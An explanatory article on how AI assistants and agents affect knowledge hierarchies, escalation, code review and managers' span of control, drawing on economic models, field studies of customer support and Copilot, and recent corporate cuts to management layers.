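# How AI assistants change organizational hierarchies and who checks AI work

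## How organizations pass hard problems from novices to experts

Most organizations sort work by difficulty. Newer or less skilled staff handle the routine cases and take problems beyond their knowledge to someone who knows more. Economists call such an organization a knowledge hierarchy, with workers in the lower layer and experts in the upper layer. Escalation happens when a worker knows she is stuck and passes the problem up. Hospitals, law firms, call centres and software companies all depend on escalation.

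Software teams are a good place to observe this arrangement because programmers leave written records of who helped whom. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) followed the software engineers of a Fortune 500 online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, these engineers were 29 years old on average and had spent 1.4 years at the company, so many were still learning the job. Each team met daily for ten to fifteen minutes, and junior engineers could use the meeting to say what was holding them up or ask a colleague to review their code. The help benefited junior engineers, but experienced engineers, who gave most of the feedback, wrote less code themselves when they sat near their teammates.

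AI assistants and agents answer questions that a junior would once have taken to a senior colleague, and they produce finished work that somebody has to check. The central question is whether this checking overloads a few senior people, and whether errors get through as a result.

### Why experts see only the exceptions

The standard economic account of such organizations is Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). It starts from the observation that production involves both common and rare problems, and that a person can solve only the problems she has the knowledge for. Learning to solve each further kind of problem takes time and money, but asking an expert takes up time the expert could spend on production. The firm has to balance the time and money spent on learning against the production lost when experts answer questions.

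A hierarchy saves money by keeping expensive knowledge in constant use. Suppose a firm has 50 workers and one problem in five is unusual. If the firm trained all 50 to handle the unusual problems, it would pay for the same training 50 times, and each worker would use it only occasionally. If it instead trained one expert to handle the unusual problems from all 50 workers, she would use that knowledge all day.

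Workers should learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to experts, a rule known as management by exception. If workers instead learned the rare problems and passed up the common ones, the firm could swap the two sets at the same training cost, and far fewer questions would reach the experts. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of his job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Ide and Talamàs (2025) quote him in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, which extends the model by adding AI agents to the hierarchy as workers or experts.

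This arrangement assumes that nobody can tell in advance who has the answer. When people can easily tell, they need no hierarchy. In an example from *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014), a householder with a wiring fault calls an electrician, not a general repairman who refers hard cases upward. Much knowledge at work is harder to match to problems because it is tacit, meaning that people build it up through practice and cannot write it out as instructions. A worker therefore often finds out that a problem is unusual only by trying to solve it.

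In this theory, people's rank depends on what they know. Garicano (2025) writes in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, "Hierarchies reflect knowledge, not power." His examples are the analyst who turns to a partner and the hospital resident who turns to an attending physician. Other economists explain hierarchy by the need to monitor people who might shirk or to coordinate different units. It is hard to tell from an organization chart which theory is right, but the theories predict different outcomes when workers learn more.

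### How many workers one expert can serve

The number of workers per expert is the span of control, and a short calculation gives it. Let each worker meet one problem a day and solve a share x of them without help. She then asks, on average, 1 − x questions a day. Let each question take a share c of the expert's day. One worker therefore uses up c(1 − x) of the expert's day, and since the expert has only one day to give, she can serve

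span of control = 1 / (c(1 − x)) workers.

With x = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the expert can answer ten questions a day and each worker asks one every five days, which gives a span of 50 workers. If the workers improve and solve 90% of their problems, the span doubles to 100 because they ask half as many questions. At 95%, it would double again to 200.

In the two-layer version of the model that Bloom and colleagues use, the firm trains workers until teaching them one more kind of problem costs as much as the expert time it saves. Suppose an expert costs the firm $200,000 a year, a question takes a tenth of her day as before, and a certain fault makes up 1% of each worker's problems. Sending that fault to the expert uses 0.1 × 0.01, or a thousandth, of her year for every worker, which costs $200. The firm should train a worker to fix the fault if it can do so for less than $200 a year, and otherwise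 leave the fault to the expert.

Espinosa and Stanton (2022), in *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations*, studied a Colombian federal agency that used a lottery to choose 63 of its frontline workers, about 12%, for training. They received 120 hours of instruction in legal analysis, writing and the specifics of their own work. An independent unit scored everyone on their weekly goals. Several months later, the trained workers' average score had risen from 71.9% to 78.5%, while the untrained workers' average had hardly changed. The trained workers also sent their managers far fewer emails.

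Managers' average score on their own goals also rose, by 2.2 percentage points, with the largest gains among those who had been in closest contact with the trained workers. Espinosa and Stanton cautiously estimate that the training caused about one point of this rise. Because managers' work contributes heavily to the agency's output, their gain made up about 45% of the programme's total benefit on that estimate. The result for workers is solid because of the lottery, while the result for managers relies on differences in email contact, which are weaker evidence. The managers' result still fits the theory closely. It is also evidence against a pure monitoring account, because the agency kept the same headcount and formal structure, and managers gained time because fewer people needed their help. The agency let managers spend that time on their own work instead of giving them more people to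 supervise. The simple formula leaves out this choice because its experts only answer questions.

### Cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication

New technology that makes it easier to know things can let people lower in an organization decide more themselves, while technology that makes it easier to ask can lead them to refer more decisions upward. Bloom and colleagues illustrate this with a nurse and an ambassador. A nurse with good diagnostic information can now treat complaints that once needed a physician. A century ago, an ambassador decided even matters as grave as war and peace on his own because consulting his government took too long, but an ambassador today decides very little because he can ask.

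In the training example, if better software cuts the cost of teaching workers about a fault from $250 to $150, workers handle the fault themselves. They make more decisions and ask fewer questions, and the span of control widens. If instead a new messaging system halves the time a question takes, sending the fault upward costs only $100. Training that costs $150 is then no longer worth buying, so workers learn less and send more questions up.

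Reducing the time communication takes may increase or decrease the span. In the earlier example, with x = 0.8 and c = 0.1, an expert serves 50 workers. If c is halved and the workers' knowledge stays the same, she can serve 100. But if the firm responds by training workers to solve only 60% of their problems, she is back at 50, and with any less training she serves fewer than 50.

To test these predictions, Bloom and colleagues used telephone interviews from the summer of 2006 with plant managers at about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether production workers set their own pace and divided up their own tasks, and how many people reported directly to the manager. The researchers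 then matched the answers with records of the software and networks each firm had installed. They used two technologies as measures of easier access to knowledge. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) gathers a company's data on orders, stocks, deliveries and staff in one system for its managers, and computer-assisted design and manufacturing helps workers on the factory floor. They used intranets (internal data networks) as a measure of easier communication.

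| Technology | Who decides | Span of the plant manager |
|---|---|---|
| ERP | Plant managers decide more, headquarters less | No prediction tested |
| Computer-assisted design and manufacturing | Workers decide more | Wider |
| Intranets | Plant managers decide less; for workers the effect is negative but not statistically significant | No significant effect |

The opposite signs for ERP and intranets are the most informative part of the result. If technology mattered mainly because it helps units coordinate, both should have pushed decisions down. Factory workers with computer-assisted tools also had more to decide, when they should have had less if technology mattered mainly because machines take over routine tasks.

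These are mostly correlations, and a firm that likes to delegate may also like to buy certain software. Bloom and colleagues tried to address this by using differences in adoption that had little to do with a firm's management style. Firms nearer to Walldorf, Germany, where the leading ERP vendor SAP has its headquarters, were more likely to have ERP, and high telecommunications prices kept some firms from building intranets. The resulting estimates had the same direction and were larger, though the authors concede that these instruments were less powerful than they would have liked. The effects in the main analysis are modest. A 60% increase in the use of computer-assisted tools is associated with a span only 0.4% wider. The study is better evidence for the direction of the two effects than for their size.

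The online retailer is a more recent case of easy communication. Asking a question takes very little effort when a colleague sits beside you. While the offices were open, engineers whose whole team sat in one building asked 48% more follow-up questions about their code than engineers whose teams were split between two buildings ten minutes apart. The difference vanished when the pandemic sent everybody home. Emanuel and colleagues found a matching change in the output of senior engineers. The gap between those on the two kinds of team disappeared when the offices closed and returned when they reopened.

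A hierarchy affects pay as well as workload. In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) model people who differ in skill and compare an economy of hierarchies with one in which everyone works alone. Differences in knowledge and wages are larger with hierarchies, and the less skilled learn and earn relatively less. A worker who can ask an expert has less reason to learn, while the expert is paid for applying her knowledge to the problems of 50 or 100 people. Making knowledge easier to acquire and making communication easier have opposite effects on wage inequality, so who gains from a new technology depends on how it affects each.

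### Escalation and review

The calculation so far rests on the assumption that a worker is never wrong without knowing it. In Garicano's model, she either has the knowledge and solves the problem, or lacks it and asks.

Real workers sometimes make mistakes without noticing. Suppose a worker handles 1,000 cases, gets 800 right, knows she is stuck on 150, and gets 50 wrong while believing they are finished. An expert who waits for questions will see the 150 but not the 50, which look just like the 800 on the surface. To find those errors, somebody has to check all 850 finished cases, or check a sample and accept that some errors will be missed. Checking finished work that nobody has flagged as wrong is called review. It is meant to catch the errors that workers don't escalate because they haven't noticed them.

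Reviewing workers' answers greatly reduces the number of workers an expert can support. Suppose c is still 0.1, but the expert also reviews everything the workers finish by themselves, and each review takes half as long as a question, or 0.05 of her day. Each worker then takes up 0.1 × (1 − x) + 0.05 × x of her day. When workers solve 80% of their problems, she can support about 17 of them instead of 50. When they solve 90%, she can support about 18 instead of 100, and even if they never needed to ask, she could support only 20. More knowledgeable workers save the expert a lot of time when she only answers questions, but almost none when she also has to review their answers. A firm can get the time back only by making review quicker, reviewing less, or giving the job to someone or something else.

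Much of the evidence on review comes from software, where review follows a written procedure. A programmer first makes a branch, a separate copy of the code where her drafts cannot affect the live version. She then opens a pull request, which submits her proposed change for review before anyone merges it into the main code. Her colleagues read the changed lines and may comment or ask for corrections before they approve. A human review with at least one written comment is called a substantive review, and an approval without any comment is called a silent approval. Platforms that host code, such as GitHub, record who did what and when, so researchers can count how many pull requests each reviewer handles and how many received no comments. The record alone does not show whether a silent approval came from a careful reader who found nothing wrong or from one who barely looked.

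At the retailer, two people usually reviewed each change to business-critical code, one from the author's own team and one who knew that part of the system. An average change to the main code-base added 346 lines across seven files and received 6.5 comments. In 70% of reviews, the reviewer had been at the firm longer than the author. Managers wanted senior staff to review code and asked them to explain their suggestions, so that reviews would teach as well as check. The firm relied on professional norms to keep reviewers thorough. It did not reward long comments, because reviewers could have earned the reward with superficial ones. Some faults still reached the live code. Between December 2020 and mid-2024, engineers had to undo 3.5% of changes completely and immediately, typically because the new code had caused an emergency.

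## The view that AI answers novices' questions and flattens hierarchies

In one view, AI assistants change hierarchies by answering questions that novices would otherwise ask experts. Much of what experts know is tacit, so novices have had to interrupt them to learn it. A language model can learn some of this knowledge from records of experts at work and make it available to every novice. Novices then solve more problems on their own, and each expert can support more novices. As a result, the organization needs fewer experts and perhaps fewer layers.

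If an assistant answers half of the workers' questions, each expert can serve twice as many workers, according to the formula for the span of control. Wider spans can also remove a whole layer of management. Suppose a firm has 1,000 frontline workers and nobody can look after more than ten people. It needs 100 supervisors, ten managers above them and one head. If everyone could look after 32 people, the firm would need only 32 supervisors and one head, with no managers in between.

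### Fewer customers ask for a manager

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from a company that sells business software to small US firms. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 of its customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, and about 3 million of their text chats with customers. A chat lasted around 40 minutes, most of which workers spent finding out what was wrong. Each team had a manager who coached its members, and frustrated customers sometimes asked to speak to a manager.

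The company bought an assistant from an AI supplier, which had trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best performers. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the worker saw the suggestions, and she could send, edit or ignore them. If the supplier had too little data on a topic, the assistant suggested nothing.

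Workers got the assistant at different times, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people gave the training, which limited how many workers could start each week, and managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to keep the service running. In an average team, 5% of workers had access in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare workers who had the assistant with those still waiting, while allowing for how well each had done before. Managers chose who went first, so the evidence is weaker than if the order had been random. But the gains were at least as large when the researchers used the date a worker's team first got access instead of the date the worker did.

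| Measure | Before the assistant | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +15% |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +15% |
| Average length of a chat | 43 minutes | −8.5% |
| Share of problems solved | 82% | +1.3 percentage points, not statistically significant |
| Chats in which the customer asks for a manager | About 6% | Almost −25% |

The gains went mostly to novices. The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Workers with less than a month in the job solved 0.7 more problems per hour, and those with more than a year gained nothing. New workers who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a rate others took eight to ten months to reach. Theory predicts this pattern for AI that only advises, and Ide and Talamàs cite the study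 as an example.

The assistant also helped most with moderately rare problems, shortening those chats by 14%. It shortened chats about the rarest problems by 11%, and chats about payroll and account access, which made up half of the total, by around 10%. Workers already knew how to handle the common problems. Help with the uncommon ones should save experts the most time.

The study's closest measure of escalation is customers' requests for a manager, which fell from about 6% of chats to about 4.5%. The drop appeared to be larger among less skilled and less experienced workers, although those estimates are noisy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on how many chats actually went to a manager, and they did not count how often workers asked for help.

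Customers asked for a manager less often, but possibly for reasons unrelated to what the workers knew. The supplier had trained the assistant to prefer empathetic replies, and customers became much more polite once workers used it. The share of problems that workers solved barely changed. The assistant clearly made novices faster, but there is weaker evidence that it let them solve problems they would otherwise have passed to a manager.

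The effect on the span of control is also smaller than a 25% drop suggests. Workers with the assistant handled about 15% more chats per hour, so requests for a manager fell by only about 13% per hour worked. If managers only answered these requests, each could serve roughly 15% more workers. But they also had other duties, including a weekly one-to-one coaching session with every team member, which takes more time as the team grows.

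The assistant may have taken over some of the coaching as well. Managers could review only a small fraction of chats, and they often pointed to a poor number, such as a long handling time, without explaining how to improve it. The assistant gave specific suggestions during the chat. When technical faults shut it down for a few minutes or hours, workers who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it, which suggests they had learned something. Such faults were rare, so this result is uncertain.

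The advice slightly reduced the share of problems that the most skilled workers solved and their customers' satisfaction, yet these workers followed the suggestions more and more often. Workers of all skill levels at the software company followed them at similar rates. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, the strongest workers were more selective. The top fifth followed 18% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 39% for the weakest fifth.

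Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the final version of their study in 2025, but the assistant they studied dates from 2020. It suggested a sentence or a link, and a worker who knew the customer's problem read the suggestion before using it. This check took a few seconds, and workers followed 38% of the suggestions on average. An AI agent that delivers finished work gives nobody this chance to check along the way, so we cannot infer from the study how much expert time such agents would save.

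Even when an assistant only advises, fewer questions may mean that more mistakes go unnoticed. Consider again the worker who knows she is stuck on 150 of her 1,000 cases and gets another 50 wrong without realizing it. Suppose an assistant answers 100 of the 150, 90 correctly and ten incorrectly, and she cannot tell which are wrong. The expert now receives 50 questions instead of 150, but 60 errors get through instead of 50. If the assistant also helps her avoid 20 of her original errors, only 40 get through. The expert receives 100 fewer questions in both cases, so a firm that counts only those questions cannot tell whether its work has improved or worsened. The software company also tracked solved problems and customer satisfaction, and neither fell on average.

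### Programmers with Copilot work more on their own

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studies maintainers, the programmers at the other end of the hierarchy, who look after open-source projects. Anyone may use and change these projects' code. Maintainers write code themselves, but they also answer outsiders' questions and review the pull requests outsiders send. Many complain that this leaves them too little time for programming.

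In June 2022, GitHub began selling Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types, to the public for $10 a month. It gave free access to maintainers of its most important open-source projects, which it chose using an internal ranking. GitHub kept the ranking method and cut-off secret, so maintainers could not manipulate their ranking to qualify. Those just above and just below the cut-off should therefore have been similar, except that one group got Copilot free. Hoffmann and colleagues started with weekly records of 187,489 developers and compared those near the cut-off.

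Among developers with free access, coding rose by 5.4 percentage points as a share of recorded activity, and project management fell by 10 points, or about a quarter. Project management here covers discussing faults and new ideas, planning, and reviewing other people's pull requests. The shift was larger among developers with less experience and fewer followers. It peaked in the third quarter after the launch and then weakened, but it was still there after two years.

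These developers also had 17 fewer collaborators than the otherwise typical 22, sent colleagues fewer requests for review, and reviewed fewer pull requests themselves. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, concludes that developers with such tools are less likely to seek help from others and that the technology could flatten hierarchies.

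That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. For most of the first year, Copilot had no chat function, so developers could not ask it questions as they would ask a senior colleague. The people who got free access were also mainly those who give help. Outsiders still have questions when a maintainer gets a better tool, and a maintainer who reviews fewer pull requests may simply prefer to write code. The drop in the reviews that developers requested is better evidence that they needed less help. The number of collaborators fell partly because developers with free access moved towards smaller projects, with fewer people to work with.

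The effect also seems too large given how few people used Copilot. Near the cut-off, about 10% of developers without free access tried it, compared with about 16% of those with free access. Project management made up about 40% of activity. If every Copilot user with free access had stopped doing project management entirely, that group's average would have fallen by about 6.5 percentage points, but the estimated fall is 10. Hoffmann and colleagues think they probably undercounted use, since they could not see licences bought by employers. Two other statistical methods also showed a shift towards coding, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

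Developers with free access made more pushes, which put code straight into a project they control, and slightly fewer pull requests, so more independent work can mean less review. The study found no sign that quality suffered, and critical security flaws were 34% less frequent in projects whose maintainers had free access. That figure is only partly reassuring because it covers only flaws that somebody has found and reported, and people may find fewer of them in projects that fewer people look at.

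### Companies that cut management layers

Some executives have already acted on the belief that AI makes managers unnecessary. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that he was cutting its staff by 40%. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that a much smaller team could do more, and do it better, with the tools Block was building. Weeks later he published an essay with Roelof Botha, an adviser to the investment firm Sequoia. According to Munis (2026), Dorsey foresees in it the complete extinction of middle management.

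Dorsey and Botha argue in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* that a leader can manage between three and eight people, so large organizations have needed many layers to pass reports up and orders down, and every layer slows the flow of information. Block's staff work remotely and leave a written record of almost everything they do. AI can use these records to track what each team is building and where it is stuck, which used to be the manager's job.

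Block plans to keep three roles. Specialists build and run the systems. Other employees take charge of a particular problem, such as the loss of merchants in one market, for perhaps 90 days. "Player-coaches" help colleagues develop while still doing technical work. People would continue to make ethical decisions and handle new or high-stakes situations. Dorsey and Botha say the change is at an early stage and expect parts of it to break.

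In Garicano's theory, managers are valuable because they know the answers to hard questions. Dorsey and Botha think managers are valuable because they carry information, so evidence from customer support and programming that novices can solve more problems alone does little to confirm their plan. ERP software is a closer precedent. Bloom and colleagues found that it moved decisions from headquarters to plant managers. This fits the claim that better information lets people decide for themselves, but the people who gained authority were middle managers.

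Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut about 20% of its staff while reporting record revenue. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said most of those who left were "measurers", a group in which he included middle managers and staff in finance, legal and internal auditing. He kept the engineers, whom he called "builders". Internal auditors check work, so a cut like this removes reviewers as well as people who coordinate or answer questions.

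Executives' explanations for such cuts are weak evidence of what AI can replace. Investors may reward companies for attributing them to AI. Block's shares closed at $54.53 on the day of its announcement and rose to nearly $69 in after-hours trading, although the company also reported a 24% rise in quarterly gross profit. Other companies have removed layers without mentioning AI. Amazon (2026) told employees that it was cutting about 16,000 roles to reduce layers, increase ownership and remove bureaucracy. In 2023, Meta pressed many managers to give up their teams or leave, well before it had AI agents that could coordinate work.

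Surveys suggest the trend is broad but do not establish its cause. Goldman reports a survey of 15,000 professionals by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, in which 41% said their company had cut management layers in the previous year. Tilo (2026), in *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?*, reports a poll of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group, in which 38% expected AI to bring fewer middle managers and only 4% expected cuts at the very top. The Korn Ferry figure includes cuts made for any reason, and the Conference Board figures are forecasts.

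Neither survey gives a span of control, and a wider span would not be enough to prove this view, because laying off managers widens the span whether or not workers ask fewer questions. Better evidence would be a fall in the number of questions per worker, followed by a wider span with no loss of quality. The customer-support study found part of the first step, a drop in customers' requests for a manager, but it did not track what the company then did with its managers' time.

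Meta has since partly reversed its cuts to management. In May 2026 it cut about 10% of its workforce, and managers were hit disproportionately. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that by September the company was asking some staff in its Applied AI division whether they would like to manage people again, citing a Business Insider report based on four unnamed people. The offer was voluntary and covered only that division. But the division trains AI models and puts them into Meta's products, and Meta had moved about 7,000 employees into it only months earlier. If AI could already replace managers' coordinating work, Applied AI should have been among the easiest places to do without them.

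## The view that AI does routine work and people handle its exceptions

A worker who asks an AI assistant questions still does her own job, but an AI agent can take over the job. In another view of where AI leads, agents do the routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to people. The hierarchy remains, with agents in the lower layer. Knowledgeable people become more valuable because each can apply her knowledge to the work of many agents.

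Ide and Talamàs, economists at Spain's IESE Business School, worked out this view in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. They asked who would do which job, and for what pay, once every firm can choose between people and AI. The answer depends on how much the AI knows and whether it can carry out work or only give advice.

### What firms can do with AI

In the model, some people can solve none of the problems that come up at work, some can solve all of them, and most are in between. Anyone who can solve a problem can also solve every easier one. Each production worker takes on one problem a day. A solved problem is worth 1 and a failed one is worth nothing. An expert spends the same amount of time on a question whether or not she knows the answer.

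Firms form freely and compete for people until no firm makes a profit, so each person earns what she adds to total output. She can be a worker, be an expert or work alone.

Ide and Talamàs treat AI as a technology that turns computing power into agents that all have the same fixed level of knowledge. They assume a single level because firms can rent computing power on demand and will run the best available model on it. An autonomous agent can do whatever a person with the same knowledge can do, so a firm can use it as a worker under a human expert, as an expert for human workers, or as a lone producer. No firm uses AI as both worker and expert, because an AI expert would be stuck on the same problems as an AI worker.

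One of the paper's examples of an AI worker is Salesforce's Agentforce, which contacts sales prospects and schedules meetings. GitHub Copilot advises a person who does the work. Many products fall in between. Harvey, a tool for lawyers, reviews documents and analyses contracts but cannot argue a case in court. Ide and Talamàs expect the real effects of AI to lie between their results for fully autonomous AI and those for AI that can only advise.

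They also assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so there are more agents than people can work with, and the extra agents work alone. The price of renting an agent therefore equals what it could produce alone, because nobody will rent one out for less. If an agent can solve half of all problems alone, it costs 0.5 a day. A person who works with an agent keeps everything the two produce beyond that price.

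The model also assumes that there are always more problems than people and agents can handle. In an extension without this assumption, where there is more computing power than the available work requires, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people still handle the problems that the AI cannot solve.

### One expert and ten AI workers

Suppose the AI can solve half of all problems, an expert can solve 80%, and each escalation takes 0.2 of her day. Each AI worker takes on one problem a day and escalates one every other day, which uses 0.1 of her day on average, so she can oversee ten of them. The ten AI workers solve five problems a day, and she solves three of the five they escalate, for a total output of 8. The AI workers cost 5 to rent, and she earns the remaining 3. If she worked alone, she would earn 0.8.

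If the AI solves a share a of all problems, the expert solves a share e, and each escalation takes a share c of her day, then

expert's earnings = (1 / c) × (e − a) / (1 − a).

The first factor is how many escalations she can handle in a day, which is five in the example. The second is the chance that she can solve a problem the AI could not, which is 60%.

The formula also explains why AI workers widen the earnings gap between experts. Working alone, someone who solves 60% of problems would earn 0.6, and someone who solves every problem would earn 1. If each oversaw the same ten agents, the first would earn 1, because she could help with only one escalation in five, and the second would earn 5.

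### Who changes roles

Ide and Talamàs call an autonomous AI "basic" if it knows as much as a worker did before AI arrived, and "advanced" if it knows as much as an expert did. The same system can therefore be basic in a country with a highly educated workforce and advanced in a poorer one.

Basic AI supplies cheap routine labour, which raises the demand for experts. The most knowledgeable workers move up to fill the new expert jobs. AI agents are now the most knowledgeable workers available, so the best experts switch to overseeing them, because an expert can oversee a larger team when it needs help less often. People who remain workers have to rely on less knowledgeable experts than before.

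Advanced AI supplies cheap expertise, so people move in the opposite direction. The least knowledgeable experts return to routine work, and the least knowledgeable workers take their questions to AI. The best experts still solve problems that the AI cannot.

To illustrate the model, Ide and Talamàs assume that knowledge is spread evenly across the population and that each question takes half of an expert's day. Their basic AI solves 42.5% of problems and their advanced AI solves 85%. Solving their equations for these values gives the following results, with earnings measured in solved problems per day.

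| AI | Share of people who are experts | Earnings of a person who can solve nothing alone | Earnings of a person who can solve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic, autonomous | 47% | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced, autonomous | 15% | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Basic, advice only | 19% | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced, advice only | 2% | 0.85 | 1.24 |

A worker who can solve no problems alone earns less after basic autonomous AI arrives because she gets worse help. Before AI, she and one other worker share an expert who solves 76% of problems and earns 0.81. Each worker produces 0.76, pays the expert about 0.41, and keeps 0.36. After basic AI arrives, their expert solves only 53% of problems and earns 0.53. Each worker now produces 0.53 and keeps 0.27, which is a slightly larger share of a much smaller output. If the AI were somewhat better, though still below expert level, the larger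 share would outweigh the lost output and the workers would earn more than before AI.

People who know exactly as much as the AI always lose income, because firms can replace them for the price of renting an agent. Someone who solves 42.5% of problems earns 0.58 before AI and 0.43 after the arrival of an AI with the same ability. The gains go to the most knowledgeable people, under either kind of autonomous AI considered here, and to the least knowledgeable if the AI is good enough.

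Basic AI also makes the largest firms smaller and less decentralized, meaning that workers solve fewer problems on their own. In this example, the widest span of control falls from 8.5 workers to 3.5 because the people who used to need the least help have become experts or work alone. Advanced AI raises the widest span to 13. The largest firm is then one person overseeing 13 agents, so it produces more than any firm did before AI. A flatter organization is therefore only one possible outcome, since basic AI leads to more experts with smaller teams.

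These results come from a model with at most two layers and only one kind of AI. The figures depend heavily on how knowledge is distributed among people and how long it takes to answer a question. If helping others takes much more of an expert's time, even the most knowledgeable people can be worse off with autonomous AI.

### When AI can only advise

Non-autonomous AI cannot produce anything without a human worker. Computing power is plentiful, so some of it goes unused, and competition drives the price of AI advice to zero. The least knowledgeable workers benefit most because they get expert help for free and no AI competes with them for routine work. In the example, a worker who can't solve any problems alone earns 0.85 with advanced AI that only advises, twice as much as she would earn if the same AI could also work autonomously.

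The most knowledgeable people prefer autonomous AI because they can use it as a cheap workforce. An AI that only advises can't work for them, and it competes with them in answering questions. Total output is also lower with advice-only AI than with autonomous AI, because computing power sits idle. A government that restricts autonomy would therefore reduce both inequality and output.

The view that AI flattens hierarchies fits this advisory case well. The share of people who work as experts falls from 24% to 19% with basic AI and to 2% with advanced AI, and those who remain have larger teams. The economics behind the two views are therefore compatible, but the views differ on whether firms will mainly use AI to help workers or to replace them.

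The evidence so far is better for AI that advises workers than for AI that replaces them. It comes mainly from the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which novices gained most. For AI that replaces workers, Ide and Talamàs cite an analysis of job advertisements by Berger and colleagues. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, advertisements for office jobs that require little knowledge declined, while those for jobs such as executive positions increased. But ChatGPT at that time answered questions in a chat window and could not do a clerk's job by itself. The change in advertisements may instead reflect what employers expected of AI, or unrelated changes in the economy.

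Ide and Talamàs also cite two cases of reorganization that they call anecdotal. In a 2022 survey, merger lawyers reported that AI had taken over routine document review and left junior lawyers more time for clients and legal analysis. This resembles workers moving up when basic AI arrives. In investment banking, researchers found that junior analysts were increasingly cut off from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had once involved them. This fits the prediction that the best experts turn to AI and leave human workers with less knowledgeable help. Neither case shows what happened to pay or the quality of the work.

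A ban on autonomous AI may also fail to protect workers if only one region adopts it. In *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (2025), Ide and Talamàs apply their approach to an advanced economy that specializes in solving hard problems and an emerging economy that specializes in routine work. They find that a ban in the emerging economy barely helps its lower-skilled workers and harms its most knowledgeable people. Presumably the lower-skilled workers gain little because they still compete with autonomous AI abroad.

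### AI with uneven abilities

The main model ranks everyone, including the AI, on a single scale, but real AI systems are better than people at some things and worse at others. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) therefore split each problem into two parts that require different knowledge. A patient, for example, needs both a correct diagnosis and a clear conversation about it. To keep this version manageable, they assume that all people have the same knowledge.

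An expert's earnings from overseeing AI workers still equal the number of escalated problems she can handle times the chance that her help is useful. A better AI escalates fewer problems, and how this affects her earnings depends on which problems it stops escalating.

In the earlier example, the AI escalates 50 of every 100 problems and the expert can solve 30 of them, or 60%. If the AI improves and solves ten more by itself, her earnings depend on which ten. If she could have solved them, her help is useful in 20 of the remaining 40 cases, or 50%. Her span widens from 10 agents to 12.5 and their joint output rises from 8 to 10, but her earnings fall from 3 to 2.5 because the better agents cost more to rent. If she could not have solved them, her help is useful in 30 of the 40 cases, or 75%, and she earns 3.75.

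The 2024 paper concludes that people earn less when AI improves at work it does worse than they do, and more when it improves at work it already does better. An AI that starts out worse than people at everything and improves gradually will first lower their earnings and may later raise them. The title refers to this dip in earnings as a valley, and also to the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a human's.

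In the 2026 version of *The Turing Valley*, the earlier conclusion depends on whether a person and an AI can combine partial solutions, for example when the AI makes the diagnosis and the doctor explains it to the patient. In other work, an expert can help only if she can solve the whole problem herself. Teaching the AI to talk to patients then also removes cases she could not have solved because the diagnosis was beyond her knowledge. If she could have solved only two of the ten problems in the example, her help is now useful in 28 of 40 cases, or 70%, and her earnings rise to 3.5.

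This condition also determines which AI would be best for people's earnings. If people can combine partial solutions with the AI and are very good at one part of the work, they earn most with an AI that is excellent at the other part and poor at theirs. If they cannot combine partial solutions and are weak enough at one part, they earn most with an AI that is as good as possible at everything. Ide and Talamàs point out that studies of human-AI teams typically do not establish which kind of cooperation the teams used.

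Both versions mainly study an economy with more AI agents than people can use. The 2024 paper also considers a shortage of agents. As AI improves, each person can oversee more agents, until people want to use more than exist. The owners of computing power can then claim part of what people and agents produce together, and people's earnings drop suddenly.

### When the AI does not know that it has failed

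Ide and Talamàs keep Garicano's assumption that workers always know when they are stuck and extend it to AI workers. The assumption fails when an agent delivers wrong work as finished.

Anthropic studied how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it, according to a summary posted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% as they gained experience. But a request for clarification may only mean that the instructions were vague, and the number of requests does not measure how many failures the agent missed.

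Ide and Talamàs do not work out what happens when an agent fails without noticing, so the following calculation extends their model to illustrate it. Suppose the expert has to check every output, and that checking and correcting an output takes as long as handling an escalation. She can now check only five outputs a day, so her span falls from ten agents to five. Together, they solve four problems. The agents cost 2.5, so she earns 1.5 instead of 3, which is still more than the 0.8 she would earn alone.

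A more capable AI makes the problem worse.

| Share of problems the AI solves | What the expert sees | Span | Output | Computing cost | Expert's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Only the failures | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 50% | Everything | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
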